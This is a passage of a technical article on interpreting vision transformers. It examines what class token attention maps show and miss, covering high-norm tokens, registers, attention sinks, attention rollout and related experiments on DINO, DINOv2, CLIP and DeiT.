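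A better mask doesn't always give a better box, either. Venkataramanan and colleagues also report that Skip-Attention raised the small ViT's CorLoc on PASCAL VOC 2012 only from 40.6 to 41.2, although it raised IoU by 5 points. Both CorLoc scores are higher than DINOv3's on the same collection, but the boxes come from different procedures, so the comparison doesn't show that a supervised ViT finds objects better.

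### Photographs with several objects

When a photograph contains several objects, the class token's map tends to highlight the one that stands out most and may leave others out. Which objects appear depends largely on how the heads are selected or combined. In Caron and colleagues' examples, some of DINO's heads highlight a small flag or partly hidden bushes. The flag disappears if the map shows only the head that best fits the main object, and averaging the heads may leave it too faint to notice.

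Such omissions affect the usual scores very differently. Suppose two people of equal size stand side by side and the map covers one of them perfectly. The map's IoU with both people together is 0.5. Under CorLoc, the photograph is a full success because the box only has to match one object, so a network could reach 100% without ever finding a second object in any picture.

The network often separates the objects even where its class token map doesn't. Caron and colleagues placed reference points on different objects and mapped the attention of the patch at each point instead of the class token's. In the examples they show, DINO separated the objects. Object-DINO only divides a picture into foreground and background, and can't determine how many objects the foreground contains. Skip-Attention's class token maps cover several objects in one published example, but a single picture is weak evidence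 of a general improvement.

If a photograph shows a large dog with a tennis ball and the classifier predicts "tennis ball", an attention map that sharply outlines the dog does not explain the prediction.

### A good outline is not evidence of use

In Caron and colleagues' results, networks with better outlines did not consistently classify better. We would generally expect them to if classifying an object required outlining it. The small ViT trained on labels had the poorest outlines of the trained networks, at 27.3, but the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 79.8%. DINO reached 77.0% with a linear classifier on the frozen network. BYOL had the best outlines, at 47.8, but its accuracy of 71.4% was the lowest of the four self-supervised methods. In Skip-Attention, a gain of 5 points in IoU came with a gain of 0.4 points in accuracy.

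These networks differ in many ways besides their maps, so the comparison can't rule out that a particular network relies on the object it outlines. But it shows that a network can classify well without a last-layer map that outlines the object, and that a better outline doesn't guarantee better classification.

An outline can be useful without explaining any decision. Rawlekar and colleagues gave the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 Object-DINO's maps as a second picture while it wrote captions. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the photograph fell from 26.2% to 18.4%. For this use, the maps only have to locate objects correctly, regardless of what DINO itself would have used to classify them.

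An explanation needs to show what the prediction depends on. A classifier may have learned to associate cows with grass, and its class token map may still outline the cow. Overlap scores can't reveal this shortcut, because computing them doesn't involve changing the cow or the field and checking whether the predicted label changes.

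## Why does the class token attend to empty background?

In many class token maps, the brightest patches lie on background such as sky, wall or water. After the usual rescaling, a few of these patches can make the object look almost black. By the time these bright spots appear, their tokens often contain much less information about the image patches they started from. Researchers still disagree about what the tokens contain instead, and why it ends up in the background.

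### High-norm tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) describe noticing the problem because DINOv2 did poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches and had worked very well with DINO. They drew attention maps for several networks and saw isolated bright spots in DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), while only DINO had none.

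The spots coincided with patch tokens whose vectors had an abnormally large norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but a small separate group had much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150, which 2.37% of patch tokens exceeded, or about six in a 16 by 16 grid. These high-norm tokens first stood out around layer 15, and only after a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them even at the Base size.

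High-norm tokens tend to form where a patch adds little to what its neighbours show. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer, and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their neighbours. High-norm tokens were also more common near the picture's border, which is usually background. But the picture's content doesn't fully determine where they form. Over many pictures, the high-norm tokens of the released DINOv2 form vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to how the training code resized the position vectors.

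To find out what the tokens contain, they trained linear models to make predictions from a single token:

| What the linear model predicted | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

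High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels. The aircraft result is the most striking, because a patch of plain background can hardly reveal the type of aircraft, so most of that information must have come from other patches through attention. On ImageNet, the advantage of high-norm tokens over ordinary patch tokens is only 3 points. These tests show that a linear model can extract the information from high-norm tokens, but not that the class token does so.

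Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks with enough training detect redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image.

### Register tokens

If the network needs storage space, giving it extra tokens should stop it from using the patches. Darcet and colleagues therefore added register tokens to the input and discarded them at the output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III from scratch with and without registers. With registers, the abnormally large norms appeared in the registers and not in any patch token, and the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps. One register was enough to remove the spots, but they used four because further registers improved classification. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

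The registers also seem to take over the information held in the high-norm tokens. On the aircraft test, DINOv2 without registers scored 73.3% from a high-norm token, and DINOv2 with one register scored 71.1% from the register. Ordinary patch tokens scored about 15% in both models. Adding registers hardly changed the whole network's classification accuracy on ImageNet. DINOv2 rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, DeiT-III stayed at 84.7%, and OpenCLIP fell from 78.2% to 78.1%.

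Registers helped LOST find objects with two of the three networks. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the share of correct boxes rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, LOST compared the patches' value vectors, which showed no spots even without registers; the spots were visible only in the queries and keys. OpenCLIP's class token may therefore give a background patch a large attention weight but receive very little from it.

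An attention map without spots does not necessarily fit the object better. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, turned average last-layer maps into masks and scored them against object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet pictures. DINOv2's IoU fell from 38.3 without registers to 33.9 with trained registers, although the share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 87.6% to 91.4%. Neither score measures whether the cleaner maps better reflect the network's output.

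Registers have since become standard in new designs. DINOv3 has four, and the updated ViT proposed in *ViT-5* (2026) has four by default. *ViT-5* attributes its model's clearer attention maps to registers together with a different way of encoding position, so registers alone may not explain how clean a recent network's maps look.

### Moving the spots by hand

Jiang and colleagues found that a few neurons create the high-norm tokens. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the widened vector inside the feed-forward step. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, the large norms appear after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and the class token's strong attention to those patches appears right afterward. Fewer than ten neurons in that step are consistently very active at those patches. DINOv2's large model has a similar small group in a later layer.

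They then changed these neurons while the network was running, copying each neuron's highest activation into a patch of their choice and setting its activations in all other patches to zero. The large norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention in the last layer. They could also arrange the bright spots in a chosen shape, such as a heart. Making the same change to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

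This is strong evidence that a spot's brightness does not depend on what the patch shows, since the photograph was the same throughout. It also means the class token's attention depends on the high-norm tokens and doesn't merely coincide with them.

Another experiment tested what happens to a patch's own content when its token becomes a high-norm token. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. In a set of about 1,000 such pictures, the written word fooled CLIP 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text with its average colour. The class token therefore takes in very little of the content of a patch whose token has become high-norm.

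The network still needs these tokens. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet pictures with class names dropped by about 20%. When they moved the activations into an extra token that started as all zeros, accuracy stayed at 71.3%, and the spots disappeared from the maps. The extra token acts as a register that can be added to an existing network without retraining. It also improved the attention masks, raising OpenCLIP's IoU from 34.7 to 40.0 and DINOv2's from 38.3 to 38.9.

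### Stored information or a constant?

A network may need high-norm tokens even if they store nothing about the picture. The softmax makes a head's attention weights for each token sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add to a token must still attend to something. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this as one explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens. In image transformers, these sinks often form on background patches.

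Sinks can work in two ways, according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026). If the sink's value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing, and the head is effectively switched off. If the value vector is large, the sink adds much the same vector to every token that attends to it. The two cases look the same on an attention map.

Several findings suggest that the addition is mostly a constant, the same for every picture. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the two largest numbers in the vectors of a 24-layer CLIP model, first with zero and then with their average value. The average contains no information about the individual picture, so if the network works with the average but not with zero, it needs the numbers only as a constant. The paper concludes that these numbers are "fixed but crucial biases" and reaches a similar conclusion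 about DINOv2's registers.

Jiang and colleagues found that spreading the activations over five extra tokens instead of one hardly changed what attention added to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985). If the extra tokens stored separate information, the change would probably have been larger. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the high-norm tokens in CLIP belong to the group of tokens that are most similar across images.

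But registers contain some information about the individual picture. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from DINOv2's four registers alone. It recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their layout. In another test, they gave a decoder the patch tokens of one picture and the registers of a recoloured version. The average colour of the rebuilt picture moved about halfway towards that of the recoloured version.

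These findings are compatible if a high-norm token has a few very large numbers that barely change between pictures and many small ones that vary. The large numbers would attract the attention and provide the constant, while a linear model could still read the aircraft type from the small ones. Jiang and colleagues also think the large numbers account for most of what a register contributes through attention. If so, the information in the small numbers may have only a small effect on the class token.

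The position of a sink matters less than its presence. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that CLIP typically produces only two or three tokens with abnormally large values per image. When the researchers masked the strongest one in the middle layers, another patch token took over its role, and when they masked that one, a third did, in a roughly fixed order. They counted a patch as a sink if the class token attended to it more than to itself.

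### Which networks have high-norm tokens?

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the original tests on more networks. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but found that bright spots and high norms don't always coincide. In the Large DINOv2, some patches with ordinary norms get very high attention from the class token.

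Size doesn't decide the matter either. Small versions of DeiT-III and the Base version of OpenCLIP have high-norm tokens, while DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 do not. To compare networks, Baxevanakis and colleagues treated the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers in each one:

| Network | ImageNet class from an ordinary token | From an outlier token | Position from an ordinary token | From an outlier token |
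|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| OpenCLIP, Base | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DeiT-III, Medium | 69.2% | 79.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| DINOv2, Small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |

In the first three networks, outlier tokens predict the class clearly better than ordinary tokens. The small DINOv2 has no real high-norm tokens, so its 2% serve as a control, and the difference almost vanishes. The loss of position information is large only in the giant DINOv2. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, even ordinary tokens contain little information about their position, so the loss can only be small.

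Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested Swin and PVT, two designs that process an image at several scales and have no class token. In Swin, outlier tokens were only slightly better than ordinary ones for predicting the class, and in PVT they were worse. The storage explanation therefore doesn't hold for every image transformer. The researchers consider the cause of high-norm tokens an open question.

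### Background patches that resemble the class token

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are a symptom of a more general problem. They measure it with a patch score, which is the cosine similarity between a patch token and the class token at the output of the network:

$$s_j = \frac{x_j \cdot c}{\lVert x_j \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

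Here $x_j$ is the final vector of patch $j$ and $c$ is the final class token. The patch score measures how similar these two vectors are after the last layer. Unlike an attention weight, it involves no query, key or softmax, and it doesn't measure how much one token contributed to the other. Because the score is divided by the norms, a token can't score highly just by having a large norm.

The box test uses ImageNet pictures with a single marked object and measures how often the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's box. For comparison, the test was also run on ResNet, a standard convolutional network, with the average of its final features in place of a class token.

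| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Images alone (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not improve the box score. DINO has no high-norm tokens, and its top patch still falls outside the box more than half the time. DINO's attention maps follow objects fairly well, so this result also shows how different the patch score is from attention. The ViTs' scores may be close to chance. If the boxes cover about 40% of the image on average, a random patch would score almost as well.

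Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input picture of a ViT trained on labels. When they masked the highest-scoring patches first, accuracy did not fall even with more than half of the picture gone, and it rose by up to 1.2 points. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches first, accuracy fell by up to 60 points with 70% of the patches masked. The classifier can therefore do without the pixels in the patches that most resemble the class token.

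One explanation, called "lazy aggregation", is that information about the object spreads into background tokens during training, and the class token summarises the image from there. Labels apply to the whole picture, so nothing in training requires the information to stay with the object, and background patches are plentiful. The claim is that the network uses the tokens at background positions, not what the background looks like. This differs from a classifier recognising a cow by the grass, where masking the grass would hurt accuracy. Masking pixels leaves the background tokens in place, so the network can still use them.

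A less specific explanation would also fit. A patch of plain sky has little content of its own, so whatever attention adds to all tokens makes up a larger share of its final vector. If the class token receives the same additions, their final vectors will be similar even if the class token took no information from the sky patch. The patch score can't distinguish this from lazy aggregation.

### Larger patches and shorter attention

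Shi and colleagues tested the two supposed causes separately. They used larger patches, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%, and they restricted attention to small windows, so that information could not travel as far in one step.

| Network | Change | Classification accuracy | Top patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | None (16-pixel patches) | 62% | 44% |
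| ViT-Base | 28-pixel patches | 55% | 52% |
| ViT-Small | None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| ViT-Small | Windows in four layers | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| ViT-Small | Windows in all layers | 63.9% | 59.8% |

Both changes raised the box score, as expected if the explanation is right, but accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points where the gains were larger. The window experiment is more convincing because larger patches change several things at once and also weaken the repeated positions in supervised ViTs and CLIP.

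Shi and colleagues also followed the box score through training. It rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44, while accuracy kept improving. They infer that lazy aggregation begins at the start of training. But a score that starts low and stays low could equally mean that nothing in training moved the patch score towards the object.

Their remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms the vector it classifies. It builds the class token's final vector directly from selected patch tokens. First it smooths each patch's vector along its list of numbers, using a Fourier transform to remove rapid changes. Then it gives number $j$ of patch $i$ a stability score,

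$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the smoothed number and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high if the smoothed number is positive and smoothing barely changed it. For each position in the vector, LaSt-ViT picks the $K$ patches with the highest scores and averages their original numbers.

Shi and colleagues expect foreground patches to be more stable under this smoothing. It isn't clear why they would be, because the numbers in a token's vector have no natural order. But the network trains with the filter in place and may adapt to it.

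The box score rose in any case, from 42.7% to 55.1% for the ViT trained on labels, from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. The high-norm tokens also disappeared. Accuracy barely changed. In a ViT with 32-pixel patches, averaging the 7 most stable of 49 patches gave 64.8% on ImageNet, compared with 64.9% for averaging all 49. But the share of correctly located objects on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 32.1% with 7 patches and 15.8% with all 49, so the improvement comes from selecting patches.

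In LaSt-ViT, attention no longer forms the final class vector, so the method does not produce a cleaner class token attention map. Shi and colleagues instead count how many times the network selects each patch. These counts show which patch tokens enter the final vector, but those tokens have already exchanged information in earlier layers.

### Comparing the two accounts

| Observation | Storage in spare patches | Background as a shortcut |
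|---|---|---|
| High-norm tokens form in patches that resemble their neighbours | Fits: overwriting them loses little | Fits: such patches are plentiful |
| High-norm tokens contain information about the whole image | Fits | Fits |
| In DINOv2, they appear only after a third of training | Fits: the network has to learn to use them | Not explained by a bias present from the start |
| Registers remove them from the patches | Fits | Not predicted |
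| Registers do not raise the box score | Not explained | Fits |
| DINO has a low box score without high-norm tokens | Not explained | Fits |
| Restricting attention raises the box score | Not explained | Fits |

The two accounts could both be right, because they mostly explain different measurements. Storage explains the large norms and the bright spots that accompany them, while the shortcut explains which patches end up resembling the class token. Shi and colleagues treat high-norm tokens as a late result of lazy aggregation, because LaSt-ViT removes both. That is suggestive, but LaSt-ViT also changes how the network produces its output, which might remove the need for high-norm tokens in some other way.

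*Beyond Classification* (2026), a study of medical images, gives a mathematical argument for why the shortcut arises. In its simplified network, which has one attention layer and averages over patches instead of using a class token, training readily leads the network to use background patches as registers. This happens because foreground patches vary a lot between images and so give a noisy training signal, while background patches are nearly constant. The argument assumes that background patches vary this little, which is more plausible for scans with a plain background than for street scenes.

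On either account, a bright background patch is not evidence that the background itself affected the label. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "gull", and the attention map shows a dim bird and one bright patch of sky. The token at that position may contain features of the gull that it collected in earlier layers. It may also provide the same value for any photograph, or receive attention weight from heads that have nothing to add.

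Painting over the patch of sky would not show which of these is true, because the network can use a blank patch in the same way or move the spot elsewhere. If the label stays "gull", the network did not need the sky's pixels, but the token at that position may still have passed information about the gull to the class token. Testing that requires changing the token inside the network, as Jiang and colleagues did.

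## What reaches the class token without showing in the last map?

A region that is dark in the last map may still have affected the prediction, because that map covers only the final attention step. The region's features can also reach the class token through an earlier layer, another patch or a register.

A classifier may label a photograph "dog" even though the last map gives almost no weight to the dog's head. The class token may have attended to the head in layer 5 and retained that information. It may also have picked up features of the head from patches on the dog's back that had absorbed them. In a network with registers, it may have received those features from a register, which the map leaves out. In each case, painting over the head could change the label despite the head's low weight in the map.

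### How attention rollout works

Attention rollout, the method behind the heat maps in the original ViT paper, tries to account for the earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, devised it for text. They write $V_l$ for the table of all token vectors entering layer $l$ and $W_l$ for that layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads. With the residual connection, the attention step becomes

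$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (I + W_l)\,V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is already a simplification, because it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward step.

Every row of $W_l$ sums to 1, and so does every row of $I$, so the rows of $I + W_l$ sum to 2. To get shares that sum to 1 again, Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

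The equal halves come from this rescaling. They are not a measurement of how much the residual connection carries. The last step is to multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The entry of $R$ for the class token and patch $j$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from patch $j$ at the input to the class token at the output. A path's weight is the product of the shares along it. The rollout map is the class token's row of $R$, laid out like a raw attention map.

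Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text transformer with six layers and a class token, which predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the class token's raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage was much smaller in DistilBERT, a pretrained text model that they tested on judging sentiment. For that model they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise interpreting the results with caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

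### A worked example

Consider a network with two layers, one class token and two patches, A and B. The patches attend only to themselves. The class token's attention weights are as follows:

| | Class token itself | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the last map, A has eight times as much weight as B. The map doesn't show that the class token gave B three times as much weight as A in layer 1.

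With equal halves, the class token's row becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) in layer 1 and (0.55, 0.4, 0.05) in layer 2. The patches' rows don't change. Multiplying the two layers gives

- class token: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33
- patch A: 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.455
- patch B: 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.215

Rollout therefore gives A only about twice B's share. Of B's 0.215, 0.05 comes from the reading in layer 2. The other 0.165 entered the class token in layer 1 and stayed there, so about three quarters of B's share is missing from the last map.

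The result depends on the assumed halves, however. If the residual connection carries a share $r$ and attention the rest, the same attention weights give very different answers:

| Residual share in layer 1 | Residual share in layer 2 | Class token | Patch A | Patch B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.215 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.837 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 1.5 to 1 |
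| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.546 | 0.171 | 0.283 | 0.6 to 1 |

In the last row, B overtakes A. Even the ranking of the patches can depend on a number that the attention matrices don't contain.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) calls the equal split a drawback of rollout, citing earlier work on the text model BERT in which attention had little influence compared with the residual connection. Like rollout, its method multiplies one table per layer, but it estimates the shares from the vectors that the tokens add. On text, it was better than gradient-based methods at identifying the words that mattered to the prediction.

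### Rollout in deep networks

Attention between real patches creates another problem. Each factor in the product replaces a token's row with a weighted average of rows from the layer below. After enough averaging, the rows can become nearly identical, so the class token's map is almost the same as any patch's map.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, describe this with a standard measure for such matrices, the Dobrushin coefficient:

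$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The difference between rollout rows can be measured as the largest share of weight that would have to move to turn one row into another. It is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two of them don't overlap. In transformers that predict people's age from blood measurements, the rollout rows became more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads information, and warn against reading it as a causal explanation of the prediction.

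*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports that the coefficient for the Large DINOv2, with rollout over all 24 layers, is 0.0022. At that value, a rollout map for a patch in the corner of the sky would be almost identical to the class token's map. The figure is for rollout averaged over many images, and averaging can only lower the coefficient, so the rows may differ more for a single photograph.

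DINOv2's real tokens do not become interchangeable. Its patch tokens can be used to label every part of a picture and to estimate depth, which would be impossible if they were all the same. The differences between them must therefore come from what rollout leaves out or assumes: the value vectors, the normalisation, the feed-forward steps, and the balance between attention and the residual connection, which DINOv2 sets with learned factors.

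The assumed balance between attention and residual connections could by itself explain much of the difference. If each contributes half at every layer, the share of a token's starting vector that passes through 24 layers by residual connections alone is 0.5 to the power of 24, or about 6 in 100 million. With a residual share of 0.9, it would be about 8%.

Multiplying the attention maps of fewer layers partly fixes this. Im and colleagues attribute full rollout's poor choice of patches to noise that accumulates from the early layers. Their layer-selective rollout multiplies only the maps from a chosen range of layers, and it picked useful patches more accurately than full rollout or the last layer alone. Using fewer maps should also leave the rows of the product less alike. The right range has to be found by testing, because it can't be determined from a single map.

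### What the residual connections carry

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured the balance that rollout assumes. At every attention and feed-forward step of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, they divided the length of the vector arriving through the residual connection by the length of the vector the step adds. A high ratio means the step changes the token little.

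The ratio was high for the class token in the first half of the network, while the patch tokens received larger additions relative to their length. In the second half, the patch tokens changed less, and the class token received much of its content from the new additions. This switch happens at about the depth where Walmer and colleagues found the repeated positions in supervised ViTs.

In the worked example, this resembles a residual share of 0.9 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2, where A is ahead by 5 to 1. The last map would then miss less than ordinary rollout suggests. But the length of a vector does not measure how much information it carries about the picture. A small addition to the class token in layer 4 may contain everything that distinguishes a dog from a bus at that point, even if the fixed vector the token started from is ten times as long.

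Patch tokens change a lot in the first half of the network, so their features plausibly mix before the class token receives most of its information from them. Raghu and colleagues also calculated how strongly a token at the centre of the picture depends on each pixel. In the early layers, it depended mostly on nearby pixels, and by the middle of the network, on pixels from much of the picture.

Patch tokens keep some of their own content. In the final layer, tokens from the interior of the picture were still most similar to the input patch at their own position. This correspondence was weaker in a ViT that has no class token and classifies from the average of the patch tokens. So a bright patch in the last map of a class token ViT is probably related to the region under it, but its token also contains information from elsewhere in the picture.

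To test the importance of residual connections, Raghu and colleagues trained several ViTs, each without them in one layer. The vectors before and after that layer were very dissimilar, whereas in an ordinary ViT even distant layers resemble each other. Accuracy fell by 4% when the layer was in the middle of the network. These networks could adapt during training, so the drop doesn't measure how much information the missing connections would have carried in a normal network. Removing a connection from a trained ViT could reduce accuracy far more.

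### Tracing the class token's final state through the layers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, estimated how much each layer contributes to what the class token contains at the end of CLIP. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is an additional model that learns to imitate the feed-forward steps of an existing network. In each layer, it turns a token's vector into a long list of features, most of which are zero. It then predicts the output of the feed-forward step in layer $j$ as a sum of contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

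$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} c_{i \to j}, \qquad \text{score of layer } i = \frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2}$$

The scores for one target layer add up to 1. A score is negative if a layer's contribution works against the total.

For patch tokens, each layer's own features accounted for most of its output, but for the class token the scores were spread widely over the layers. Several early layers scored at least as high as the final layer. Much of what the last feed-forward step adds to the class token can therefore be predicted from its state in earlier layers, before the last attention step.

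This conclusion depends on the transcoder imitating the feed-forward outputs well, which it did for the class token. When the transcoder replaced the class token's feed-forward outputs in all 12 layers of a CLIP model, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 80.9%, compared with 80.4% for the original. When it replaced the outputs for all tokens, accuracy fell to 68.9%.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then checked the scores by removing contributions to the class token's last feed-forward output, choosing the layers separately for each picture:

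| Pictures | All contributions | Without the highest-scoring layer | Only the four highest-scoring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.5% | 74.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
| COCO | 43.3% | 42.8% | 43.0% |

On ImageNet-100, removing one high-scoring layer lowered performance by more than 5 points, while removing the eight lowest-scoring layers had almost no effect. The scores therefore evidently reflect something the classifier uses on that dataset. On COCO, neither removal made much difference. Four layers are nearly enough for any one picture, which qualifies the finding that the signal is spread across layers.

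The transcoder models only the feed-forward steps, so it shows which layers matter to the class token but not which patches. The scores also don't show exactly which layer information enters the class token at, because the token keeps its earlier content. The same feature may be available in layers 4 to 11, and the transcoder can learn to take it from any of them.

### Returning dropped patches

An experiment in faster training gives more direct evidence about patches that receive little attention from the class token. *SkipViT* (Ataiefard, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ranked the patches of a small 12-layer ViT by the class token's attention, averaged over the heads. Partway through the network, it removed the lowest-ranked patch tokens, which skipped several layers and rejoined the others unchanged near the end. A comparison network permanently replaced them with a single token, their weighted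 average.

All networks learned from scratch on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures:

| Patches removed | What happened to them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.17% |
| 45% at layer 6 | Replaced by one averaged token | 68.39% |
| 45% at layer 6 | Returned at layer 11 | 70.64% |
| 55% at layer 6 | Returned at layer 11 | 70.16% |
| 30% at layer 4, 30% at layer 7 | Returned at layer 10 | 69.73% |
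| 30% at layer 4, 30% at layer 7 | Returned at layer 11 | 69.40% |

With 45% of the patches removed, returning them gave 2.25 points more than averaging them. So a patch that gets little class token attention at layer 6 can still be useful in the last two layers. This fits the view of Ataiefard and colleagues that background regions can slightly guide the classification. The differences of a few tenths of a point are weaker evidence, because separate training runs of the same network can vary by that much.

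The ranking still contained useful information, because the network could go without more than half of the patches for several layers without losing accuracy. It only became useful after some training. Accuracy was 67.18% when Ataiefard and colleagues removed patches starting in the first epoch, while the attention weights were still close to random, and 69.73% when they waited 15 epochs.

SkipViT doesn't show how the returned patches help. The class token may attend to them directly, or other patches may attend to them in layer 11 and pass information to the class token in layer 12. Its networks were also trained with patches removed, so an ordinary ViT may distribute information differently.

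### What the last layer reads in small and large DINOv2 models

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined the last layer itself. People usually read its map on the assumption that the class token's output is a weighted average of patch features, with the attention weights as the weights. Lappe and Giese call this the patch integration assumption. In a model with registers, the output of the last attention step has two parts:

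$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The map shows only the sum over patches. Lappe and Giese tested how much of the output comes from that sum by setting the attention weights on either the registers or the patches to zero and recomputing the output. They left the residual connection out of this comparison and studied it separately, in DINOv2 models without registers.

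They compared the outputs with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two versions of a network treat the same pictures as similar. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two versions' outputs, one picture per row, with the average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The table $XX^\top$ holds the similarity between every pair of pictures, and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal. CKA is 1 if both versions arrange the pictures in the same way, even if one version's vectors are all scaled or rotated together.

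The results on photographs from COCO depended strongly on size:

| DINOv2 size | Parameters | Last-layer attention, with registers | Output from patches alone, with registers | Last layer without registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | Mostly on patches | Almost the same as the full output | Uses patches and earlier state |
| Base | 86 million | Mostly on patches | Almost the same as the full output | Uses patches and earlier state |
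| Large | 300 million | More on registers | Poor match | Uses patches and earlier state |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | More on registers, but varies widely | Poor match; registers alone come closer | Dominated by earlier state |

In the giant model, the class token gave most of its attention to the patches for some photographs and almost none for others. A single rescaled map doesn't show which case applies, because it leaves out the registers' weights.

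Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output and then gave it the output from patches alone. They used one training picture and one test picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the classifier's top five. The classifier did poorly for the two larger models, which shows that it relied on something other than the patch output. The patch output may still contain information about the class, which a classifier trained on it might find.

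A clean attention map can differ greatly from the layer's output. For one photograph, the giant model with registers produced a map without the bright spots that appear in the model without registers. Lappe and Giese summed the patch features using the weights from this map and compared the result with the layer's full output, which includes the registers. The cosine similarity was -0.009, so the two vectors were almost perpendicular. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is smaller for other photographs.

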